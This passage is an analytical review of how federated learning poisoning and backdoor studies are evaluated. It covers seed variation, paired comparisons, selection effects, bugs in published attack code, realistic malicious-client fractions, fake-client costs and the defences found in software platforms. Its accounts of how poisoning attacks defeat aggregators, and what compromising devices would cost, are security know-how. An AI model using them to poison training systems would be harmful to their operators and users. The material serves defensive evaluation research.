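An interval also reflects only what changed between the runs. On public datasets, *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026) uses five seeds that vary the starting parameters, the allocation of data to clients and the randomness of training. The train-test split stays fixed, and the paper describes its uncertainty as conditional on that split.

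Whatever stays fixed makes the runs resemble each other, and extra runs can't average it away. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one result and $\rho$ the correlation between results that share the fixed choices, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ points and $\rho = 0.3$, the standard error is 1.3 points after five runs and would fall only to about 1.1 with infinitely many.

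Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much different sources of randomness affect results in ordinary, non-federated training. The choice of training and test data caused the most variation. Starting parameters generally caused less than half as much variance, and the search for good settings caused about as much as the starting parameters. When they changed only the starting parameters, even 100 runs were no more informative than about two runs in which everything changed. Changing everything except the settings was far better, and 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when the settings were searched for again in each run. So an experimenter who has time for only five runs should draw a new split, a new set of malicious clients and new starting parameters for each one.

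If single runs vary by 2 points, chance alone will rarely separate two of them by more than about 5.5 points. An attack that takes CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82% to 10% has therefore clearly done damage, even without five seeds to confirm it. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) defends its single-seed runs on the grounds that results varied much less between seeds than between methods in preliminary runs, though it used three seeds to compare aggregation methods. This argument is sound if the preliminary runs came from the same conditions, but the spread measured without attackers is a poor guide to the spread when an attack may make training collapse. The 0.2-point gap between FLTrust and DnC on IID CIFAR-10 in the FedSGD results of Zhang and colleagues is too small to support a ranking, and their tables give averages without any spread.

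### Why should aggregators share their seeds?

Changing everything between runs makes individual results noisier, but it doesn't have to make a comparison unreliable. Each row of the invented results below is one seed, for which both aggregators use the same starting parameters, data split, malicious clients and client sampling.

| Seed | Aggregator A | Aggregator B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
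| 1 | 71.0% | 69.5% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 74.0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 68.0% | 67.0% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 79.0% | 76.5% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 73.0% | 71.0% | 2.0 |
| Mean | 73.4% | 71.6% | 1.8 |
| Standard deviation | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 |

The two aggregators differ by 1.8 points on average. Pairing the runs by seed gives a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.5. Without pairing, the interval is −4.1 to 7.7, which is too wide to show a difference. Pairing narrows the interval because seed 3 was hard for both aggregators and seed 4 was easy for both, and subtracting their results within each seed removes this shared variation.

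Pairing helps only to the extent that the two results are correlated, and software can easily break that correlation. If an aggregator draws random numbers from the same generator that picks the clients, as DnC might when it selects coordinates, the two runs will sample different clients from the second round on. Using separate generators for the data split, the clients, the batches and the aggregator prevents this.

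The interval assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which is wrong when runs either withstand the attack or collapse. Lian and colleagues therefore report the mean difference, the range over the five seeds and how many seeds agree on the sign. If neither method were better, all five signs would still match with probability 2/32, or 0.0625, so this sign test needs at least six seeds to reach the customary 0.05.

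Too few seeds can also hide a real difference. In *MedFL-Stress* (2026), which compares four federated methods for outlining brain tumours, an apparent improvement over FedAvg had a p-value of 0.436 over five matched seeds. The paper attributes this to the low statistical power of such a small sample, so the result is inconclusive rather than evidence of no difference.

With very many seeds, even a trivial lead of 0.1 points becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest asking how often A beats B in matched runs, and calling the difference meaningful if A could plausibly win more than 75% of the time. For independent runs with a standard deviation of 2 points each, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to an average lead of 1.9 points. In simulations with 50 runs, their criterion wrongly declared a winner in about 5% of cases and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.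 Comparing single runs and requiring a lead the size of a typical published improvement wrongly declared a winner in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. However, their method estimates its uncertainty by resampling the observed wins, which is unreliable with five runs. If A wins all five, every resample also contains five wins, and the calculated uncertainty is zero.

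### Three wins on three datasets

Now suppose a new aggregator beats an old one on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with enough seeds to be sure of each result. If both were equally good across tasks in general, and each dataset were an independent coin toss, the new one would win all three with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.125.$$

If one method beats another on all three datasets, the one-sided sign-test p-value is 0.125. The two-sided value, which also counts three losses, is 0.25. Winning on all three is therefore weak evidence about a fourth dataset. A two-sided value below 0.05 would require six wins out of six.

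The evidence is somewhat weaker than three independent datasets would provide, because results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tend to agree. If they always agreed, there would be only two independent comparisons, and the one-sided p-value would be 0.25. Researchers also use these three datasets because they are small, free and familiar, and a p-value can't correct for the fact that they weren't drawn at random from the tasks that matter.

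Running more seeds doesn't show whether a difference would hold on other datasets. A paper with five seeds per dataset could count 15 wins out of 15 and calculate a two-sided p-value of 0.00006, but that p-value applies only to new seeds on the same three datasets. *Inclusive Federated Learning* pools its results in a similar way, over five aggregation strategies and five seeds, and warns that the pooled test shows only a coarse overall direction and supports no claim about any single strategy.

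The sign test ignores the size of each win, but three wins by 20 points each are more convincing than three by half a point, mainly because an effect that large probably has a cause that the experimenter can find and test elsewhere.

### The best of many

The top score in a large comparison usually reflects luck as well as a good method. Suppose 17 aggregators, the number of defences Zhang and colleagues include, are equally good, and single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best result is expected to be 3.6 points above the average and the worst 3.6 points below it, so a table would show a spread of about 7 points and a clear winner. A second run would probably produce a different winner.

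The table shows how far the best result is expected to exceed the true average, assuming the results are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Equally good candidates | One run each | Mean of five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 17 | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |

Matched seeds reduce the lead further, since luck that all candidates share can't affect which one wins. The simplest remedy is to rerun the winner and its closest rivals with new seeds and report only those results.

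The first row also applies to a single method run three times. The paper on SATA, a backdoor attack, reports a success rate of 86.7% after 100 rounds without attackers. Lian and colleagues found that this figure is the best of three runs. If such runs vary by 4.7 points, as in their own CIFAR-10 experiments, taking the best of three adds about 4 points.

Running many comparisons also produces some small p-values by chance. Among 17 aggregators there are 136 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would yield about seven false positives if none of the aggregators differed. The one significant result in *MedFL-Stress* has a p-value of 0.019. Six independent tests of methods that don't differ would produce at least one value that low about 11% of the time.

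Unequal tuning works the same way, except that readers don't see the discarded candidates. If researchers try five settings of their own aggregator but only one of the baseline, and report the best of the five, luck alone adds an expected 2.3 points when the settings are equally good. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes that gain, but not any real improvement from finding a better setting, which was impossible for the baseline because only one setting was tried.

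Tuning can account for a very large part of a difference. Lian and colleagues first chose the attackers' number of local training passes using the attack in which all four attackers share the full trigger. With that number, two, splitting the trigger lowered the success rate on MNIST by 56.1 points. They then let each attack use the best of two, four or six passes. Both did best with six, and the split trigger's success rate was 1.7 points higher. The first comparison was honest and carefully paired, but it had mostly measured the effect of tuning the number of passes for only one of the attacks.

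Aggregators have many such settings, including the clipping radius $\tau$ and the number of updates that DnC discards. A fair comparison tries the same number of configurations for each aggregator and chooses among them using seeds that are not used for the final results. Lian and colleagues used seed 0 for calibration and reported results for seeds 1 to 5. Before those runs, they stored the chosen settings with a digital fingerprint so that any later change would be detectable.

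### Mean, worst case or rank?

Once each cell is reliable, the experimenter still has to combine the results across attacks. The following accuracies are invented, and each is precise enough that random variation can be ignored.

| | Aggregator A | Aggregator B | Aggregator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 78% | 66% | 81% |
| Sign flipping | 78% | 65% | 80% |
| ALIE | 76% | 64% | 79% |
| Min-Max | 50% | 60% | 10% |
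| **Mean** | **70.5%** | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| **Worst case** | 50% | **60%** | 10% |
| **Average rank** | 2.0 | 2.5 | **1.5** |

Each aggregator wins on one of the summaries. The mean is the model's expected accuracy if the attack is drawn at random from this list, so it depends on which attacks are included. Adding three attacks with the same results as Min-Max would put B ahead of A, at 62.1% against 61.7%.

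Worst-case accuracy is the model's accuracy under the most damaging attack on the list. It comes from a single cell, so chance affects it more than it affects a mean over four attacks.

The average rank shows how often an aggregator beats its rivals but not by how much, so C comes first even though Min-Max destroys its accuracy. The average rank is useful when accuracies on different datasets have no common scale, but it depends on which other aggregators are compared. If we added three slightly weaker variants of A, C would fall from third to sixth under Min-Max, its average rank would become 2.25, and A would lead with 2.0.

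Counting wins also ignores the size of the differences. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* reports that its own defence, CRAFT, was the best under five of six attacks on Fashion-MNIST but only two of six on CIFAR-10. CRAFT stayed close to the best under the other four attacks on CIFAR-10, so the drop from five wins to two makes it look much less consistent than it was. Readers can choose their own summary when a paper reports the full table of results.

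### Errors in the code

All of these calculations assume that the program did what the paper describes. When the researchers behind *BackFed* read the official code of published backdoor attacks, they found several cases where it didn't:

- **Triggers in the wrong place.** Most attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the image's pixel values. A real attacker would have to add it to the original image.
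- **A3FL.** The code lets poisoned pixel values run from −2 to 2, while *BackFed* gives the valid range as 0 to 1. Correcting this made the attack much weaker.
- **3DFed.** A mistake in calculating the distances between clusters impaired the DeepSight defence, so the attack looked harder to detect than it was.
- **Neurotoxin.** The attack trains and tests its backdoor on the same poisoned data, so a high success rate may partly reflect memorised images.

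The A3FL case is not clear-cut, because the right limits on pixel values depend on at which step of preprocessing the code applies them. Simple scaling puts the values between 0 and 1, but many programs then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, after which CIFAR-10 values run from about −2 to 2.

The reported errors that changed results favoured the attack. This needn't involve dishonesty, because researchers will search the code for a mistake when their new attack fails but have less reason to look when it succeeds. This is another selection effect, and running more seeds doesn't remove the error because every run repeats it.

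A programming error can also look like a finding. In the first version of their program, Lian and colleagues passed batch-normalisation statistics through the defences as if they were ordinary updates. These statistics are running averages that some networks store alongside their parameters, and treating them as updates broke the defence runs on CIFAR-10. If they had not noticed, readers could easily have concluded that the defences fail on harder images. They corrected the code and repeated all of those runs.

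Shared code helps with much of this because it gives every method the same split, metrics and baseline, and everyone who uses the code gets any corrections. But it can't make the settings equally suitable for every method, and a mistake in a shared component affects every result. *BackFed* acknowledges that its own code may contain errors, for example in trigger placement.

Small examples with answers that can be checked by hand catch some of these mistakes. González and colleagues include one in their ByzFL paper, with three honest updates, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and one attacker that sends their mean with its sign reversed, (−4, −5, −6). The trimmed mean with one value cut at each end should return (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). These tests check the aggregator and the attack's formula, but they would not have found a trigger added at the wrong step or a backdoor tested on its own training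 images.

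## Do the results carry over to deployed federated learning?

Correct code and enough seeds make a result reliable for the simulated system, which may differ a lot from a deployed one. The typical benchmark resembles federated learning among cooperating institutions much more than federated learning on phones.

| | Typical image benchmark | Phones | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 20 to 100 | thousands to billions | 2 to 100 |
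| Clients per round | all | a small sample | all |
| Clients that drop out | none | some in most rounds | hardly any |
| Data | balanced images, divided artificially | mostly text, different on every phone | medical or bank records, for example |
| Malicious fraction | often 20% or more | estimated at 0.1% or less | at least 1% if one institution is malicious |

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google trains models on phones. A phone can take part only while it is idle, has enough power and is on an unmetered network, and it may drop out before it finishes. The models have millions of parameters, so they are similar in size to those in the benchmarks, but a round can combine updates from thousands of phones. For some models, including Gboard's, secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the server can recover only their total. Krum,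 the median and the trimmed mean need individual updates, so using them while keeping the updates hidden would require much slower cryptography, like that in *PRoVeFL*.

The sample of phones isn't perfectly random either. An attacker could keep its devices plugged in and online all day, so they would be eligible more often than ordinary phones. Google's earlier system limited this advantage by letting each phone contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

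### How many clients could an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) estimated what fraction of clients could plausibly be malicious in production. For phones, it put the limit at about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The second figure is lower because the attacker has to break into the device's software instead of just feeding it false data. These estimates are informed judgements based on earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not measurements.

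The paper's main argument is that compromising enough devices would cost too much. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that many hijacked phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might compromise a much larger fraction of the phones, but could probably control the server as well.

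However, a given budget buys a fixed number of devices, so the percentage of malicious clients depends on how many users the app has. Adding 100,000 phones to an app with 350,000 users would make 22% of its clients malicious. The estimates therefore fit Gboard better than a small app. They also assume that the provider keeps out fake accounts.

### Do simple defences suffice?

*Back to the Drawing Board* tested much larger client populations than most earlier work. It divided FEMNIST among 34,000 clients, with 50 participating per round, and CIFAR-10 among 1,000, with 25 per round. With 1% malicious clients, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and norm clipping each lost less than 1 point of accuracy in most settings. In a longer test with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% malicious clients, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost no accuracy, while norm clipping lost less than 5 points.

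A short calculation shows why a simple defence can be enough. If the server shortens every update to a length of at most $\tau$, the malicious clients' total contribution to the average has a length of at most

$$\frac{f}{n}\,\tau.$$

This is $0.2\,\tau$ with 20% malicious clients and $0.0001\,\tau$ with 0.01%, which is 2,000 times smaller. Malicious clients can also shift the median less when there are fewer of them, by about 0.001 standard deviations at 0.1% compared with about 0.3 at 20%.

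At such low fractions, robust aggregators give similar protection, so the amount of computation they need matters more. With 5,000 clients in a round, Krum would compare 12.5 million pairs of updates, while norm clipping only needs to compute the length of each client's update.

The paper's more surprising claim is that even plain averaging "converges with high accuracy" under realistic attacks, but the evidence for this is weaker. For model poisoning of FEMNIST with 0.01% of clients compromised, the introduction reports a 10-point drop in accuracy, while a later section reports a drop of about 2 points. For CIFAR-10 at the same percentage, the paper reports a fall from 86.6% to 82.9%, but 0.01% of the usual 1,000 clients would be a tenth of a client, and it is unclear how the experiment represented that.

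The choice of metric matters even more, because the paper reports the highest accuracy in any round, which can hide a collapse of the model. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by a huge number, such as $10^{20}$, and ruins the model the first time the server selects a malicious client. With three malicious clients among 34,000, the server would select one about twice in 500 rounds on average, and in roughly one run in nine it would never select one.

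The results therefore don't show that plain averaging survives the attack. If 0.01% of clients were malicious and each production round selected 5,000 clients, about 39% of rounds would include at least one malicious client, so the first collapse would come within a few rounds on average. According to the paper, selecting more clients per round makes this attack stronger.

Norm clipping prevents the collapse, but it is not enough when a high fraction of clients is malicious. Mozaffari and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients and about 10% malicious ones. Accuracy was 52.5% with fake clients that had no data and 41.7% with compromised clients. The norm limit also has to be tight. On FEMNIST with 30% compromised clients, raising the limit from 0.5 to 2 increased the accuracy drop from 29.9 to 34.6 points.

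### A test with 60,000 malicious clients

Khan and colleagues used an even larger population and text instead of images. They trained a small language model on posts from the programming site StackOverflow, treating each of the dataset's 342,477 users as a client. The server selected 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds and used plain averaging.

The Fang attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious, but it weakened as Khan and colleagues lowered that fraction. They use a round figure of 300,000 clients, so 20% would be 60,000 malicious clients, which they consider impractical.

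The paper gives two thresholds for the share of compromised clients below which the attack stopped working. It first reports that plain averaging is unaffected below 5%, then that the attack has no impact below 2%. Both can be true if the attack did nothing anywhere below 5%, but only the 2% threshold is consistent with both statements. Even 2% of the 342,477 users is about 6,850 clients.

Khan and colleagues contrast this with *Back to the Drawing Board*, which found some damage to plain averaging even at 0.01%. The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. The Fang attack was designed to get past robust aggregators, so its updates are fairly moderate. An attacker who knows the server uses the mean can instead send a vector of any length. The StackOverflow server also used the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by a running measure of recent update sizes and so limits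 how far one huge update can move the model. The result shows that plain averaging can dilute a moderate attack, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is safe.

Random sampling alone doesn't explain the result either. With 2% malicious clients and 50 clients per round, about 64% of rounds would include at least one malicious client. A large population gives no protection by itself, since a random sample contains the same malicious fraction on average. *XFED* also tested 10,000 clients on the Purchase dataset, with 100 per round. Its attack did more damage as the malicious fraction rose from 1% to 30% and worked very well against plain averaging.

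### Backdoors under less convenient conditions

Chen and colleagues built a framework called TFLlib in 2026 to test attacks under more realistic conditions. It simulates 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% are malicious, and ten clients take part in each round. Malicious clients can see one another's updates but not those of honest clients. The server uses FedAvg without any robust aggregator. The six datasets include images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), film reviews, news articles, shopping records and hospital records.

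Each attack runs in two settings. In the ideal setting, devices are equally fast, connections are perfect and clients have IID data, except in FEMNIST, which keeps its natural division by writer. In the practical setting, the data follow a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.9, devices differ in speed and some updates fail to arrive.

Several backdoor attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions their success depended much more on the dataset and varied more between rounds. On the hospital records, the EdgeCase attack, which uses rare inputs, stayed effective at every fraction of malicious clients tested, while three others did poorly. On the shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients often succeeded at one fraction, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that fraction too, so an operator would probably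 have noticed. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 and on both text datasets.

More malicious clients did not always make an attack more successful. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks are unreliable under realistic conditions. Some of the irregularity may be chance, because they don't mention repeating runs with different seeds in their description of the set-up.

The practical setting is also fairly mild. A Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 gives more even data than the 0.5 or 0.1 used in many other experiments, and 100 clients is very few for a study of phones. Chen and colleagues partly credit random participation for the weaker attacks, but by their definitions the two settings differ only in data, devices and connections. Since all three change together, the results can't show which one weakened the attacks.

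TFLlib also includes untargeted attacks such as Fang, Min-Max and ALIE, but Chen and colleagues published only the backdoor results because the others were incomplete. They conclude broadly that earlier studies overestimate the risk of poisoning, but they published no TFLlib results that support this for untargeted attacks.

### What do the platforms offer?

Chen and colleagues also listed the security features of 14 software platforms for federated learning. Their table shows which robust aggregators they found in each platform and whether the platform is meant for simulation, deployment or both.

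| Platform | Developer | Meant for | Robust aggregators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FederatedScope | Alibaba | both | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| IBM FL | IBM | deployment | Krum |
| Flower | University of Cambridge | simulation | Bulyan, Krum |
| FATE | WeBank | deployment | none |
| MindSpore Federated | Huawei | deployment | none |
| PySyft | OpenMined | deployment | none |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | deployment | none |
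| PaddleFL | Baidu | both | none |
| FedML | University of Southern California | both | none |
| TensorFlow Federated | Google | simulation | none |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | simulation | none |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | simulation | none |
| FedLab | UESTC, China | simulation | none |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | simulation | none |

Only two of the eight platforms meant for deployment list a robust aggregator, and operators don't necessarily use it. But 12 of the 14 platforms offer differential privacy, which adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one client. Differentially private training normally clips each client's contribution, limiting its size, before adding the noise, so these platforms may already have a simple defence against poisoning. Clipping works as a defence only if the server can enforce the limit. If the phone does its own clipping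 and secure aggregation hides the result from the server, a compromised phone can skip the clipping.

Google's latest system for Gboard changes what a malicious phone can do, because the phone uploads encrypted training data instead of training a model itself. The training program runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide the data even from the operator. Daly, Xiao and colleagues report better accuracy and stronger privacy guarantees than with the earlier system.

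This system was designed for privacy, but it should also make model poisoning harder. A compromised phone can still upload false data, but it no longer computes its own update, so an attacker can't send an arbitrary vector. The attacker also has to choose the data before training begins and can't adjust the attack from round to round. The server's program can clip contributions itself, and it could apply a robust aggregator to individual updates without revealing them to the operator. For such a system, data poisoning is a more relevant test than Min-Max or the Fang attack.

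### Where a large malicious fraction is realistic

Systems that connect institutions are the clearest exception to the low estimates. If ten hospitals train a model together, one malicious hospital makes up 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. With five hospitals, it makes up 20%, the usual benchmark figure.

*Back to the Drawing Board* considers model poisoning impractical in such systems because the institutions have contracts and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would risk prosecution. The paper did not test this claim about likelihood. It did test data poisoning by the institutions' users, with up to 50 institutions, and found almost no effect even under plain averaging. In that test, many honest institutions outnumbered an institution full of malicious users, but a group of five would have fewer honest institutions to offset it. An institution can also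 do damage by accident. A fault that mislabels a hospital's scans would affect every round, and an aggregator can't distinguish it from an attack.

An attacker can also make a large fraction of clients malicious cheaply by adding fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri have protections against fake clients, but expect weaker protections in apps that are built on third-party software or open to anyone with a social media account. An attacker can run several simulated Android phones on one computer and fully control each. By their estimate of $1 per fake client, adding enough to make up 20% of the clients in a system with 300,000 honest ones would cost about $75,000. Compromising 60,000 real clients instead would cost $6 million under their assumptions.

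Backdoors may not need a large fraction of malicious clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* cites an experiment in which a single malicious client made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen example every time. It also notes that label flipping can insert a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though untargeted label flipping fails against undefended training. Its reassuring results for small fractions of malicious clients therefore apply only to untargeted attacks.

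### Which findings should transfer?

Findings that follow from an aggregator's formula should hold in any deployment. One client can control an unprotected mean whether the data are digits or text messages. Krum's guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ clients to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, so it doesn't cover even one malicious member in a group of four institutions.

Krum's weakness on uneven data also seems to carry over to settings with more clients. With CIFAR-10 divided unevenly among 1,000 clients, *Back to the Drawing Board* gives an accuracy of 46.9% for Krum, 84.2% for the median, 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 86.6% for the mean.

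Accuracy drops measured with 20% malicious clients should not be used to predict the damage at 0.1%. An aggregator that is 10 points more accurate in the benchmark may have no measurable advantage at 0.1%, and could do worse than norm clipping if it discards useful updates. The benchmark fractions are realistic for small groups of institutions, but the experiments should use the kinds of data those institutions hold and the actual number of members.

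Defences that rely on a client's history need to be retested on phones or redesigned. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector and FedRecover incompatible with phone-based systems because clients take part too rarely. In their StackOverflow test, the server selected clients 75,000 times from 342,477 users, so most users never took part. Centred clipping could have a similar problem if it relies on momentum that each client builds up over many rounds.

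In their own tests, operators can estimate how many devices an attacker could afford, convert that number to a fraction of their own population, and use their real round size and clipping limit. They also need a reliable estimate of accuracy without an attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* points out that a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, so a small but lasting loss that would be obvious in a benchmark could go unnoticed in deployment.
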